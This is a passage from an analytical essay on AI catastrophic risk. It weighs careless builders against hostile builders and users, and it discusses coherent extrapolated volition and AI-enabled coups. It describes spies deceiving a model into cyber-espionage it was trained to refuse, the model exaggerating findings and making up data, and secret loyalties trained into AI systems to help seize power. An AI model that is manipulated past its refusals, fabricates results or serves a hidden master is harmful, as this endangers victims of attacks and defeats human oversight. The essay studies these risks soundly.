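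A kind researcher and a doomsday cultist could cause the same catastrophe, but the cultist would have intended it, which makes it misuse rather than an accident. Yudkowsky's ranking therefore holds only if few of the people able to build a superintelligence would want to cause a catastrophe.

### Who would build it first

Yudkowsky gave no figures for how much likelier the researchers were to succeed first. Two years later he gave a general reason to expect mistakes rather than malice: few people would knowingly push a button that would cause a global catastrophe, but people might confidently push one whose effect they had misunderstood. Who finishes first matters because, according to the argument, one mistake would be final. If the first superintelligence destroyed humanity, a hostile builder who was a year behind would never finish.

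This premise has held up well for terrorists. The most capable AI systems in 2026 come from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which employ many specialists and spend enormous sums. But a hostile government is harder to dismiss than al-Qaeda, because it could pay for a large AI project, recruit scientists and keep the work secret.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) thought there was a real chance of dangerously "un-nice" AIs, but only because many governments would create them on purpose. In a blog post answering Yudkowsky point by point, he agreed that AIs would not automatically be nice. He found the prospect of dangerous ones no more frightening than the un-nice governments that already existed. Giving AIs a greater role made him a little less worried, because human error and passion had played such a large part in nuclear politics.

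Caplan had also agreed that an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might kill people for their atoms. A commenter pointed out that people could then easily make a dangerous AI by accident, without any malevolent government. This is a good reply to Caplan's explanation of where dangerous AIs would come from. But Caplan also rejected the idea that AIs would rapidly become far more capable, and people could probably stop a paperclip-making AI that was no smarter than they were. His disagreement with Yudkowsky was therefore more about the intelligence explosion than about governments.

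Another commenter on Caplan's post argued that hostile governments are few and tend to be less intelligent than others because they suppress the flow of information. Suppressing information might slow them down, but it can't be relied on to stop them. The Soviet Union suppressed a great deal of information and still put the first satellite into orbit.

Cheaper computers could let many more people try to build advanced AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that any one careless amateur was unlikely to succeed, but that there were many of them and faster computers kept making their task easier. Hostile amateurs would benefit too, but unless they made up a growing share of builders, the first to succeed would probably still be someone who meant no harm.

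Some builders are neither well-meaning nor hostile. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger separate human error from "human terror" and place between them people who knowingly accept a small chance of disaster for personal gain. Their example is the owners of large AI companies who put profit ahead of safety. If such an owner caused a catastrophe, it would be an accident because he did not want it, but it would be odd to call him well-intentioned. Yudkowsky's prediction that companies would build advanced AI first can be right even if he was too generous about their motives.

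### A calculation with two chances

The ranking depends on how hard it is to specify an AI's goals correctly, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Let *s* be the chance that the first builder of a superintelligence succeeds at this, and *h* the chance that this builder is hostile. Assume that the two are independent, that any builder who fails causes a catastrophe, and that a hostile builder who succeeds also causes one.

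Error then causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − *s*. Malice causes one only when the builder solves specification and is also hostile, which has probability *s* × *h*. Error is the greater danger when 1 − *s* exceeds *s* × *h*, or when *s* is below 1/(1 + *h*). If one builder in twenty is hostile, *h* is 0.05 and the threshold is about 0.95.

| Chance of solving specification (*s*) | Catastrophe from error | Catastrophe from malice |
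|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.050 |

Error is 180 times as likely as malice to cause the catastrophe when specification is very hard (*s* = 0.1), but malice is about five times as likely as error when specification is nearly solved (*s* = 0.99). The builders' characters are the same in both rows, and hostile builders become the greater danger because they can now get what they want.

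If specification is hard enough, *h* matters little. Even if every builder were hostile, the threshold for *s* would be 0.5, so anyone who thinks builders would fail more often than not should rank error above malice, whether or not they know anything about terrorists or governments. Karnofsky's estimate that even a carefully checked design would probably end in disaster corresponds to an *s* below 0.1.

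The calculation also matters for choosing what to work on. The chance of a good outcome is *s* × (1 − *h*), which is 0.095 when *s* is 0.1 and *h* is 0.05. Removing every hostile builder would raise it only to 0.1, while doubling *s* would raise it to 0.19. If *s* were 0.99 and *h* stayed at 0.05, removing hostile builders would raise the chance more than perfecting specification would.

Builders who want everyone dead complicate this because they succeed even when specification fails, but they barely change the threshold. If all the hostile builders are of this kind, and every catastrophe they cause counts as malice, then malice has a probability of 0.05 whatever the value of *s*, and error has a probability of 0.855 when *s* is 0.1.

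Bostrom's 2002 list fits the same pattern. He ranked malice above error for nanotechnology, where he listed precautions against accidents that amount to a high *s*. He put error first for superintelligence, for which he listed no such precautions.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy ranked the dangers the other way. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), he argued that a deliberately malevolent AI is the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, because its designer can also include every other kind of fault. He compared how bad different AIs would be if they existed, whereas Yudkowsky compared how likely different builders were to cause a disaster. A deliberately murderous AI might well be harder to fight than a runaway maker of smiley faces, but if neither can be stopped, that makes no difference to the people they kill. However, a builder who wanted his victims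 to suffer could cause something worse than extinction.

The calculation is weakest in assuming that hostile and well-meaning builders are equally likely to specify an AI's goals correctly. Yudkowsky thought hostile builders who managed it would be unusual people.

### The cautious terrorists

To explain why, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who could create the first superintelligence and give it the goal they intended. They keep all their usual aims, including the destruction of Israel and the United States. But they have avoided many tempting errors, so they must be used to checking their own work and suspecting that they are wrong. He suggested that such people might also fear spoiling the future through some moral mistake they could not see.

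One of the terrorist programmers asks the others to imagine advising an atheistic American Jew who is writing a superintelligence, so that even he doesn't ruin the future of Islam. They first think of telling him to follow the Qur'an, but he would never agree. Any advice he might accept would have to be advice he would also want them to follow. Yudkowsky thought this would lead both sides to something like his own proposal, an AI guided by humanity's better-informed wishes. The terrorists would expect the result to favour Islam and the American would not, but neither would need to build that outcome into the AI.

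The story is ingenious, but it treats two kinds of self-doubt as one. Programmers can doubt that their code expresses what they want without doubting that they want the right thing. Solving specification requires only the first doubt. The engineers who built the V-2 rocket for Nazi Germany, for example, tested it repeatedly and corrected many faults, and it killed thousands of people in London and Antwerp.

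Yudkowsky made the claim tentatively, writing that "perhaps" one could imagine terrorists with moral caution. He also accepted that some projects might be run by people who simply wanted to own the world, and he excluded those before asking whether the rest would have anything to fight over.

Even if caution and technical success go together, that link protects people only while each builder has to solve specification alone. A careful team might publish its solution, or a spy might steal it. A hostile builder could then use the method without any of the habits of mind that produced it.

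Yudkowsky also supported his view by explaining why people kept asking about terrorists. He argued that human minds evolved in tribes of about two hundred people, where arguing about politics could change what happened, so shouting about enemies still feels like progress. He wrote that to save the human species, people must first "ignore a hundred tempting distractions". He was worried enough about distraction that he made people donate to the Institute before speculating on the SL4 mailing list about what his proposed AI would decide. The donation was $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for an unlimited pass.

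He was probably right that people find a villain easier to think about than a flaw in a goal. Bostrom had made a similar point about good stories. But a tendency to overrate enemies doesn't show how dangerous they are, and people who enjoy technical problems may overrate those too. Distraction by villains can explain why someone neglected careless researchers, but ranking the two dangers still requires an estimate of who would build a superintelligence first.

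### The restatement of 2013

Nine years later the Institute, by then called MIRI, set out its position in about a page in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), which mentions hostile people in its first sentence. MIRI wrote that its primary concern was that nobody knew how to create a self-improving AI with known and stable preferences, not so much that bad actors might create one. It therefore saw its main task as research rather than trying to stop bad actors.

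The quoted words are only a comparison, so they are consistent with hostile builders being dangerous. MIRI then presented this view, and others, as a consequence of five factual claims: the intelligence explosion, instrumental convergence, the complexity of value, the fragility of value, and what MIRI called the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an intelligent agent could have almost any set of preferences.

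None of the five mentions hostile people, so they can't establish how many hostile builders there are or how soon one might succeed. By the calculation above, they wouldn't need to if they showed that builders were more likely than not to fail. They come close to showing this for builders who pick a goal carelessly, and MIRI argued that any "grab-bag" of good-sounding ideas would lead to a bad outcome. But they don't show how often serious researchers would fail after years of work, and MIRI itself described the extra difficulty of building a Friendly AI as large but limited.

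MIRI also argued that even if the builders succeeded, their characters might matter little. It hoped that if two projects each built an AI that worked out for itself what people would want on reflection, the results would be of roughly equal value even if one project's researchers were 20 per cent kinder. This applies only to projects that choose to consult everyone's wishes, since a dictator who could specify a goal would be free to specify his own.

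At the end of the statement, MIRI warned about a careless rival. It wanted a Friendly AI project to have some advantage over competitors, so that a less well-funded group did not build "a much sloppier self-improving AI" first. By 2013, then, the ranking of careless builders above hostile ones had become a starting assumption. MIRI said more about why it is hard to build a good goal into an AI than about why hostile people were the lesser danger, and it did not discuss people who might misuse an AI that somebody else had built.

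### Hostile users

The al-Qaeda question was about terrorists who *write* an AI, and every step of Yudkowsky's answer is about builders. A hostile user can do harm with a system that other people built, if he can get it to help him, without solving specification or reaching superintelligence before anyone else. This is the most serious gap in the argument, because the well-meaning companies that Yudkowsky expected to come first can supply hostile users with that system.

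Others drew the distinction more clearly. Yampolskiy separated AIs that people deliberately make dangerous before release from AIs that people use for dangerous ends afterwards. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of many such classifications, used his as its starting point and gave the example of someone using a language model to write fake news for political gain. Turchin and Denkenberger listed bioterrorists' use of AIs with narrow abilities among the dangers researchers had not explored enough.

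Leaving out malicious users made more sense if AI went quickly from being harmless to being unstoppable. In a fast intelligence explosion, there would be hardly any time when AI was powerful enough to help a terrorist but too weak to pursue its own goal against everyone's wishes. By 2026, that period had already lasted long enough for people to misuse AI in serious ways.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets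 and approved the most important steps.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, but the spies deceived the model about the task. They did not need to solve the problem of specifying an AI's goals themselves, because Anthropic had already partly solved it by making Claude good at following instructions.

The group also had to check Claude's claims, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, including passwords that did not work. To that extent, Yudkowsky was right that an unreliable AI serves nobody, whatever their intentions. But a spy can discard a false result and try again, which the builder of a superintelligence could not do, so an AI that is sometimes wrong can still be very useful to a criminal.

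The practice spread within a year. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted the practice. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy had each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, thieves reached systems holding the records of tens of millions of airline passengers.

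Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. The count comes from one company and includes people who achieved little, so it can't be compared with a count of accidents. Outsiders also can't easily check Anthropic's reports of attacks on its own product. But the count does show that hostile users are numerous, unlike hostile builders of advanced AI.

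The number of hostile people matters more among users than among builders. If only the first superintelligence matters, hostile builders who finish later make no difference, whereas every hostile user gets a separate try. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people a year try to commit mass murder with an AI's help and each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent in a year and 63 per cent over ten years.

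### Whether misuse could end humanity

A defender of the Institute can reply that it was asking what might destroy humanity. By that measure, the theft of passenger records, or even a far worse crime, matters less than a superintelligence with the wrong goal. The reply is plainly correct about the spying and the thefts, whose victims can change their passwords, repair their systems and go on living.

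Biological weapons are the harder case. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a lead author on the 2016 paper on AI accidents, wrote in January 2026 that biology was the area of misuse that worried him most. In a passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he said this was because biological attacks could be very destructive and were very hard to defend against. He thought that unskilled attackers might gain the most from AI.

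The same essay mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* quotes Amodei's fear that AI would give a "disturbed loner" the ability of a trained virologist. Joy feared in 2000 that knowledge alone would give extreme individuals such power. Amodei worries that AI could supply that knowledge to somebody who has never managed to acquire it.

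The evidence that AI can already help someone make a biological weapon is incomplete. In January, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote that models without safeguards were "likely now approaching" the point where they could help someone with a science degree but no biology training make one. In September Anthropic reported that it had blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that might have made a virus more dangerous. The research could also have led to better vaccines, so the request does not prove that anyone planned an attack.

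The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (WDBO, 2026) that Anthropic judged its 2025 models to have been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help an expert with dangerous biological research. The company could no longer say the same of its current models and had restricted their answers more tightly. This uncertainty does not mean it found that the models can help cause a pandemic.

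Even a very deadly pandemic would probably leave survivors, since some people live in remote places and others would isolate themselves. Turchin and Denkenberger considered whether people would also survive computer viruses with narrow AI abilities. They concluded that an attack in one area, such as transport or household machines, would not cause extinction. But several attacks at once, or one virus that could affect almost every computer, might cause extinction or the end of civilisation, either of which they called a global catastrophe. They thought people could prepare if such viruses appeared gradually, but that a sudden or coordinated attack would be much harder to survive.

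So the reply is not enough to dismiss hostile users, because it shows that most misuse is survivable but not that the worst cases are. The Institute's allies had taken those cases seriously. In his 2002 list, Bostrom put a genetically engineered disease immediately below badly programmed superintelligence. If AI makes such a disease easier to produce, part of the danger he listed under biology is now also a danger from AI.

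The reply does show why a less likely accident might still deserve more attention. In an invented example, a 10 per cent chance of an attack that kills ten million people means an average of one million deaths. A 1 per cent chance of an accident that kills all eight billion people means an average of 80 million, not counting people who might have been born later. The comparison would reverse if the accident were a thousand times less likely. The result depends on the probability of a superintelligence that nobody can stop, which evidence from present-day AI can't settle.

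If nobody knew how to give a superintelligence a goal, a hostile user could not make it obey him any more than its builder could. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore weakest for AIs like those of 2026, which follow instructions well enough to be useful and are too weak to resist being switched off. Misuse could do more harm than error for a long time, and error could still be the greater risk when somebody builds a superintelligence. Amodei put the two dangers in much the same order. According to SiliconANGLE, his essay turned to misuse as the problem that remains once people can be sure that AIs won't "go rogue and overpower humanity".

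## Who controls an AI whose goals are correctly specified

If builders learn how to give a superintelligence exactly the goal they intend, what it does will depend on what they want, and an AI that faithfully serves one person could leave everybody else without any say in the future. This case counts for little in Yudkowsky's ranking of careless builders as more dangerous than hostile ones, because he assumed that most builders would fail before they learned to specify goals correctly. But he and Bostrom had both written about the case by 2003, and his 2004 proposal was partly an attempt to stop anyone, including himself, from taking over the world.

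### One aggressor among many AIs

The Institute's 2001 book on Friendly AI discusses Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are minds running on computers. They live in "polises", communities that might each be a few metres across and hold trillions of inhabitants. The polises are at peace, and Yudkowsky wondered why, since a single aggressor is enough to start a war and twentieth-century weapons had improved much faster than the defences against them. He thought either attack or defence might prove stronger with the best achievable technology.

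He worried about both possibilities. If attack is stronger than defence, one hostile polis can destroy the others. If defence is stronger, a ruling class can create trillions of conscious minds inside its own polis and torture them, and nobody outside can break in to rescue them.

Yudkowsky then supposed that every AI to reach superhuman ability ran its own polis, so that people could live under whatever definition of friendliness they chose. Most of these AIs would be good, but eventually one would attack and swallow everybody not already protected by another superintelligence. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If, for illustration, one AI in twenty is an aggressor, the chance of finding at least one is more than 50 per cent among the first 14 and 90 per cent among the first 45. He did not say whether the aggressor's makers had made it aggressive deliberately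 or by mistake.

Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to prevent both disasters by becoming the "Sysop" (short for "system operator"), a single operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People could do as they liked unless they tried to harm someone. A man who tried to turn some of the matter he owned into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error.

The Sysop scenario gives one AI unlimited power. Yudkowsky argued that people tend to abuse power because doing so helped their ancestors, and that a mind designed from scratch need not share the tendency. He also denied that the programmers would choose the Sysop, since a Friendly AI would take the role only if it predicted good results. He treated "No one entity can be trusted with power" as a factual claim that the AI should act on if it proved true.

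The plan protects people from human tyrants by setting up something that nobody could overthrow, so it is only as safe as the specification of the AI's goals. An AI with the wrong goals would have every reason to take power. Somebody also has to build the Sysop, and a team that could build one to serve everybody could presumably build one to serve the team instead. The book's list of common questions includes "Who are you to decide what 'Friendliness' is?", and Yudkowsky answered, "Absolutely nobody!" He wanted the programmers' morality to count for no more than anyone else's once the AI was mature. Decent programmers would behave this way, but his answer doesn't restrain any others.

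### Bostrom's two ways to fail

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) thought a superintelligence should have philanthropy as its top goal, and he described two ways it might end up with a different one. Its creators might decide to build it to serve only a select group, or a well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing its goals. Such a mistake could produce a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories, or it could produce what he called a false utopia, which looks desirable now but has permanently lost something essential to human life.

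Bostrom did not say which failure was more likely. He saw no technical obstacle to the selfish one, since a machine could serve "some particular human" as its top goal without any wish to rebel. Like Yudkowsky, he expected a superintelligence to protect whatever goal it started with, so a dictator's AI would probably not grow wiser and change sides.

Bostrom argued that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. If a superintelligence could provide enough, he reasoned, even a tiny share would guarantee someone a very long and very good life, so including everyone mattered more than the exact division. He also suggested asking the superintelligence how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memory and intelligence. A year later, Yudkowsky built a full proposal on a similar idea.

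### How coherent extrapolated volition would work

Yudkowsky introduced the idea with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred believes it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky called Fred's request his decision, and used *volition* for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

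To find out what Fred would want, the AI would correct his factual beliefs and also predict how his choices would change if he thought faster, were closer to the person he wishes he were, and had spent longer growing up alongside other people. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

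He tried to measure how such predictions can go wrong. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, *muddle* is how far a person's wishes contradict each other, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. If the distance is short, Fred would agree as soon as he heard the explanation, but if it is long, he would find his own supposed wish incomprehensible.

The AI would repeat this for everyone alive and act where the results agreed, which is what "coherent" means in the name. It would weigh how strong and clear a preference was as well as how many people held it. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent. He gave no formula, but for that to happen, each person in the minority would have to count at least six times as much as each person in the majority.

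He wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. In his example, people's distant future selves value cheesecake enormously for reasons that nobody today could understand. That is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the predictions were too chaotic to use, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

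Yudkowsky meant this to be an *initial dynamic*, a first procedure for asking people what they wanted, and not the permanent government of the world. The answer might be a different AI, a constitution or no AI at all. Two days after writing the essay, he decided that he had confused the two himself. If every change needed broad agreement, people might never replace the programmers' first design, so he moved most of the rules about agreement to a possible later arrangement. He left the old version in the essay to show that he was still working the problem out.

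### Dennis, who wants to own the world

Most of the people who sent Yudkowsky ideas for an AI's morality proposed a few principles for it to obey. He complained that none of them asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky later imagined Archimedes building a lasting AI with the fixed moral code of ancient Greece. It would still approve of slavery today. Having it change its morals at random wouldn't have helped, because most random changes would be foolish. They asked what strategy people today would want Archimedes to follow if they couldn't tell him which of his beliefs were mistaken. People building AI now also don't know which of their own moral beliefs are mistaken.

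Yudkowsky made it a rule that the programmers must not hijack humanity's future. He called them "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no bigger vote than anyone else. He admitted that they would still have great influence, because somebody has to define volition before an AI can extrapolate it. But he thought they could at least try not to favour themselves.

A second rule was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI. If its makers plan to have it serve one country or religion, everyone else has a reason to stop them or build their own first. If the AI would consult all of humanity no matter who built it, building it first brings little advantage. He meant his story of the cautious al-Qaeda programmers to show that even bitter enemies might settle on such a design.

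Critics told Yudkowsky that not everyone would consider his proposal fair. A man named Dennis, for example, might think fairness requires that he own the world. Yudkowsky asked the critics what general rule they would recommend if they could not put their own names into it. None of them would recommend giving the world to Dennis. The test resembles the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it.

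That answers a critic who is worried on Dennis's behalf, but Dennis himself may not care whether his claim is fair. If he controls the AI project, he can put in his own name and ignore the test. Yudkowsky's two rules bind only the builders who accept them, and people have the least reason to fear the builders most likely to do so.

### Who counts, and the judge with an off switch

Even if the builders follow the rules, extrapolating everyone's wishes raises the question of who counts as "everyone". Yudkowsky would start with the billions of people now alive and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. A six-month-old baby is a harder case because the expectation that babies will grow into people like their parents exists in the parents. An AI that developed only the wishes already in the baby's mind might produce a strange super-infant and never an adult.

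Several readers wanted the AI to give each person their own wish, so that no majority could impose anything. Yudkowsky replied that people could vote to switch from a collective decision to individual ones, but if they began with separate wishes, they could not change the rules that separated them. The programmers would then have to get those rules exactly right for ever. He admitted that his design was wrong if libertarians were correct about coercion.

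The majority might also be bad. Yudkowsky imagined a case in which only 20 per cent of people were kind after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent would protect themselves but might let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule would not harm the majority. They might even vote to exclude everybody else. The result would resemble the cruel polis of 2001, but with majority support. He called it "a real possibility".

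One reader asked Yudkowsky why he didn't write in a bill of rights. He answered that the perception of a right as inalienable exists only in people's minds, so the AI would have to look there anyway. He added that if he wrote ten rights him、he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that people's extrapolated wishes would include a bill of rights. He similarly objected to giving extra weight to the wise and kind, because whoever defined "wise" and "kind" would be taking over the world by proxy.

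As a safeguard, Yudkowsky suggested a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and answer only yes or no. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. Programmers who disliked the result could stop the project and perhaps try another definition of humanity's wishes, but he would allow them about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives them 1.6 bits of influence (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Someone who could look through thousands of outcomes and pick a favourite would be steering.

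The judge may decide badly, though. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have recoiled from interracial marriage and voted to cancel that future. Yudkowsky expected some part of any good future to horrify people today. If the judge refuses whatever horrifies him, he blocks moral progress, but if he makes allowances for it, he may let through something monstrous. Yudkowsky left open whether the plan needed a judge at all, and thought a better theory would settle the question.

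The office also concentrates power, because one person would decide whether the plan went ahead, and anybody who could bribe, threaten or replace that person would share in the decision. Limiting the judge to a single yes or no reduces this danger a good deal, since a corrupt judge could withhold the AI from humanity but couldn't redirect it to serve himself.

### Whether wishes agree, and whether anyone would adopt the plan

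Yudkowsky had some reasons to expect agreement. People often disagree because they have different facts or haven't thought enough, and the AI would correct for both. He also thought that hatreds would cancel out while goodwill would add up. Israelis and Palestinians may each wish the other harm, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everybody well, so their wishes reinforce each other. This assumes that hatred would be weaker in the people we wish we were, but someone may hate on principle and wish to hate more. Yudkowsky accepted that "there is nothing humanity wants" was a possible answer, and said programmers must never force a different one.

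Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, argued that a prediction of the future is a range of possibilities, and doubted that a single set of wishes would fit all of them. If the Singularity Institute's AI shut itself down for that reason, humanity would be safe from that AI, but other people could still build superintelligences by other methods.

Yudkowsky could reply that he wanted only "emergency first aid" for humanity, which would need agreement on very little, since people who disagree about nearly everything may still agree that they don't want to die. But this first aid would have to include stopping hostile builders, and people might disagree sharply about how to do that.

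Hibbard also doubted that the Institute would get to carry out the plan, because it was competing with Google, IBM, Microsoft and the United States Department of Defense. If it did come first, he expected the American government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He cited the case of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and, by Hibbard's account, received similar treatment. Hibbard added that the government later largely gave up trying to suppress encryption research. However, a government that held the first superintelligence for even a short time might be able to keep control of it.

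Yudkowsky's doubts went further than most of his critics'. He wrote that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He worried that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person, and that avoiding such models might bias the predictions. He was also unsure that extrapolating people's wishes would bring out the best in them. Such admissions are unusual from someone proposing how to decide humanity's future, and they count in his favour. But they also mean that in 2004 nobody had a goal ready to put into an AI, even if they had known how.

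### Hibbard's case for public control

Hibbard raised his political objection before he criticized CEV. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he called the Institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error. The 2001 book had predicted that any AI rules enforced by Congress would be completely unworkable. Yudkowsky told him that Congress couldn't understand how little it knew, and Hibbard answered that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Institute.

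The underlying argument is that people have roughly similar intelligence, so even a powerful man needs others and has to fear them. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) argued that society had gradually moved towards treating people as equals and that intelligent machines threatened to reverse this. People can choose the motives of their machines, although they can't redesign the competitive motives they themselves evolved with. He wanted a broad political movement to regulate the machines. According to *New article published at JET* (2008), a blog notice of one of his later papers, he thought the existing social contract also assumed that people have limited lifespans and share the same basic motives, and that technology would end all of these conditions. In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard proposed publishing AI designs, partly to discourage corruption.

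In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard was more worried about an AI that knew the values of its rich and powerful masters perfectly well and dominated everyone else for them than about one that exterminated people because it couldn't learn their values. He called the first a political risk and the second a technical risk. He thought many AI experts were complacent because they considered only the technical risk and did not take it seriously.

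Muehlhauser shared the political worry and was unsure which problem was harder. But he thought Hibbard had given no reason to expect the technical problem to be manageable. Hibbard conceded that he had no proof of a solution and that their intuitions differed. Hibbard's ranking is weak here because the case he feared, in which a machine learns its masters' values and acts on them, can arise only if its builders succeed at what the Institute thought they would probably fail to do.

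Some readers of the dialogue argued about how bad success of that kind would be. One feared a "1% machine", built to serve the most powerful hundredth of humanity, and thought this much more likely than an accident that destroyed civilisation. Another thought a selfish club's AI would be tolerable. If the club's members cared about outsiders just enough to give them 0.001 per cent of the AI's resources, that could still be plenty. Bostrom's remark about tiny shares supports this argument, but the argument fails if the members care nothing for outsiders or want them to suffer.

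Hibbard himself pointed out that some groups want to subjugate or exterminate others, and suggested that an AI learning human values might need "semantic surgery" to remove such wishes. He did not say who would perform it. Whoever did would decide which human values counted, a power Yudkowsky had tried to deny to the programmers. Public control would at least make these people answer to voters, but voters may belong to groups that want to harm others too.

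### A war over AI, and coups that use it

Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains out of evolved neural networks, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that people would fight a war over whether to build superintelligence. He expected it late in the twenty-first century, between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who think the risk to humanity is too great. The Terrans would have to strike before the machines were finished, and he thought the weapons of that time could kill billions.

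De Garis's war could happen even if the builders knew exactly how to specify a goal, so long as the Terrans didn't believe them. Yudkowsky's rule against giving people a motive to fight would not prevent it, because the Terrans object to building the machine at all. But two mass movements would need time to form and arm themselves, and they would not have it if an intelligence explosion took days. The war also results partly from the danger the Institute described, since the Terrans fight because they fear losing control of the machines. It is neither an accident with an AI nor necessarily a misuse of one, so it fits better in the later category of structural risk.

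In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the fear of powerful masters more precise. They point out that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners' attempt to take over the government collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group no longer needs people's cooperation to seize power.

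Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or company might deploy AIs that are openly loyal to him, leaving no human subordinate able to refuse an illegal order. Somebody inside an AI company might train a hidden loyalty into its systems, which other institutions, including the armed forces, would then adopt without knowing whom the systems served. Or a few people might keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers. The plotters would need AIs that are better than human experts at such work, but these could be much less capable than the Sysop.

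This is the best argument for putting human purposes first, because it repairs the main weakness in Hibbard's. The AI only has to follow its master's orders reliably for long enough to put him in power, without understanding everything he values or serving him well forever. Partial success at specification could be enough for that, though it would not be enough to make a superintelligence safe.

The argument still depends on claims that nobody can test yet. Armies would have to hand real authority to AIs without adequate checks, and the plotters would need a large lead over everyone else, which is less likely if many firms compete, as Hanson expects. Rivals with similar AIs could also use them to detect and resist a coup.

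### Obedience as a danger

Using an obedient AI to seize power is misuse even if the person who does it thinks he will rule well, because he still intends to dominate others. Cases where nobody intends this are harder to classify. Hibbard worried that machines would take away people's means of earning a living, and the owners who let this happen might only be trying to cut their costs. The result could still look much like rule by a small group.

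The Institute would have called an AI that did any of this "unFriendly", but accidents and hostile builders require different remedies. Better methods of specifying goals reduce accidents but increase the danger from hostile builders, as the earlier calculation with two chances showed.

Obedience may also be easier to achieve than coherent extrapolated volition. An AI that follows one person's orders does not have to model eight billion minds, predict how they would mature, or find out where they agree. Suppose, for illustration, that builders have a 60 per cent chance of learning to make a superintelligence obey someone, but only a 20 per cent chance of also learning to make it act on everybody's considered wishes. There is then a 40 per cent chance that they can build Dennis's AI but not Yudkowsky's, in which case the outcome depends on who gives the orders.

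Builders who can make an AI obey can also make it refuse to help with a coup. They might train it to put the law above any individual's orders, or to report an order to rig an election. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal or add an exception for himself. The refusal would protect people only if outsiders could check what the AI had learned.

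## Competition between builders and the policies proposed

A builder who means no harm may still skip precautions because a competitor is close behind. Like the greedy builder Karnofsky described, he may cause an accident by ignoring safety advice he already has. Research into safer methods would not be enough to prevent such an accident.

Yudkowsky discussed competition between AI builders in the policy chapter of his 2001 book *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He asked who would be able to build an AI as computers improved, how much of an advantage a careless project would have over a careful one, and what anyone could usefully do about it.

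### Cheaper computing and less skilled builders

Yudkowsky's 2004 warning that faster computers make it easier to build an AI but not to make it Friendly goes back to this chapter. He pictured the skill needed to create an AI as a line, far above human ability in 2001 but slowly falling as computers improved. Below it was a row of peaks, one for each of the best AI projects. AI would arrive when the line fell to the highest peak.

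In 2001 Yudkowsky thought creating an AI was harder than making it Friendly. Anyone who could create one on an ordinary computer of the time would be vastly smarter than he was and, he hoped, would know far more about Friendliness. More computing power would later make an AI easier to create without reducing the skill needed to make it Friendly, so Friendliness would become the harder problem. "Any good hacker" might then be able to build an AI, and with enough computing power somebody might even create one by accident.

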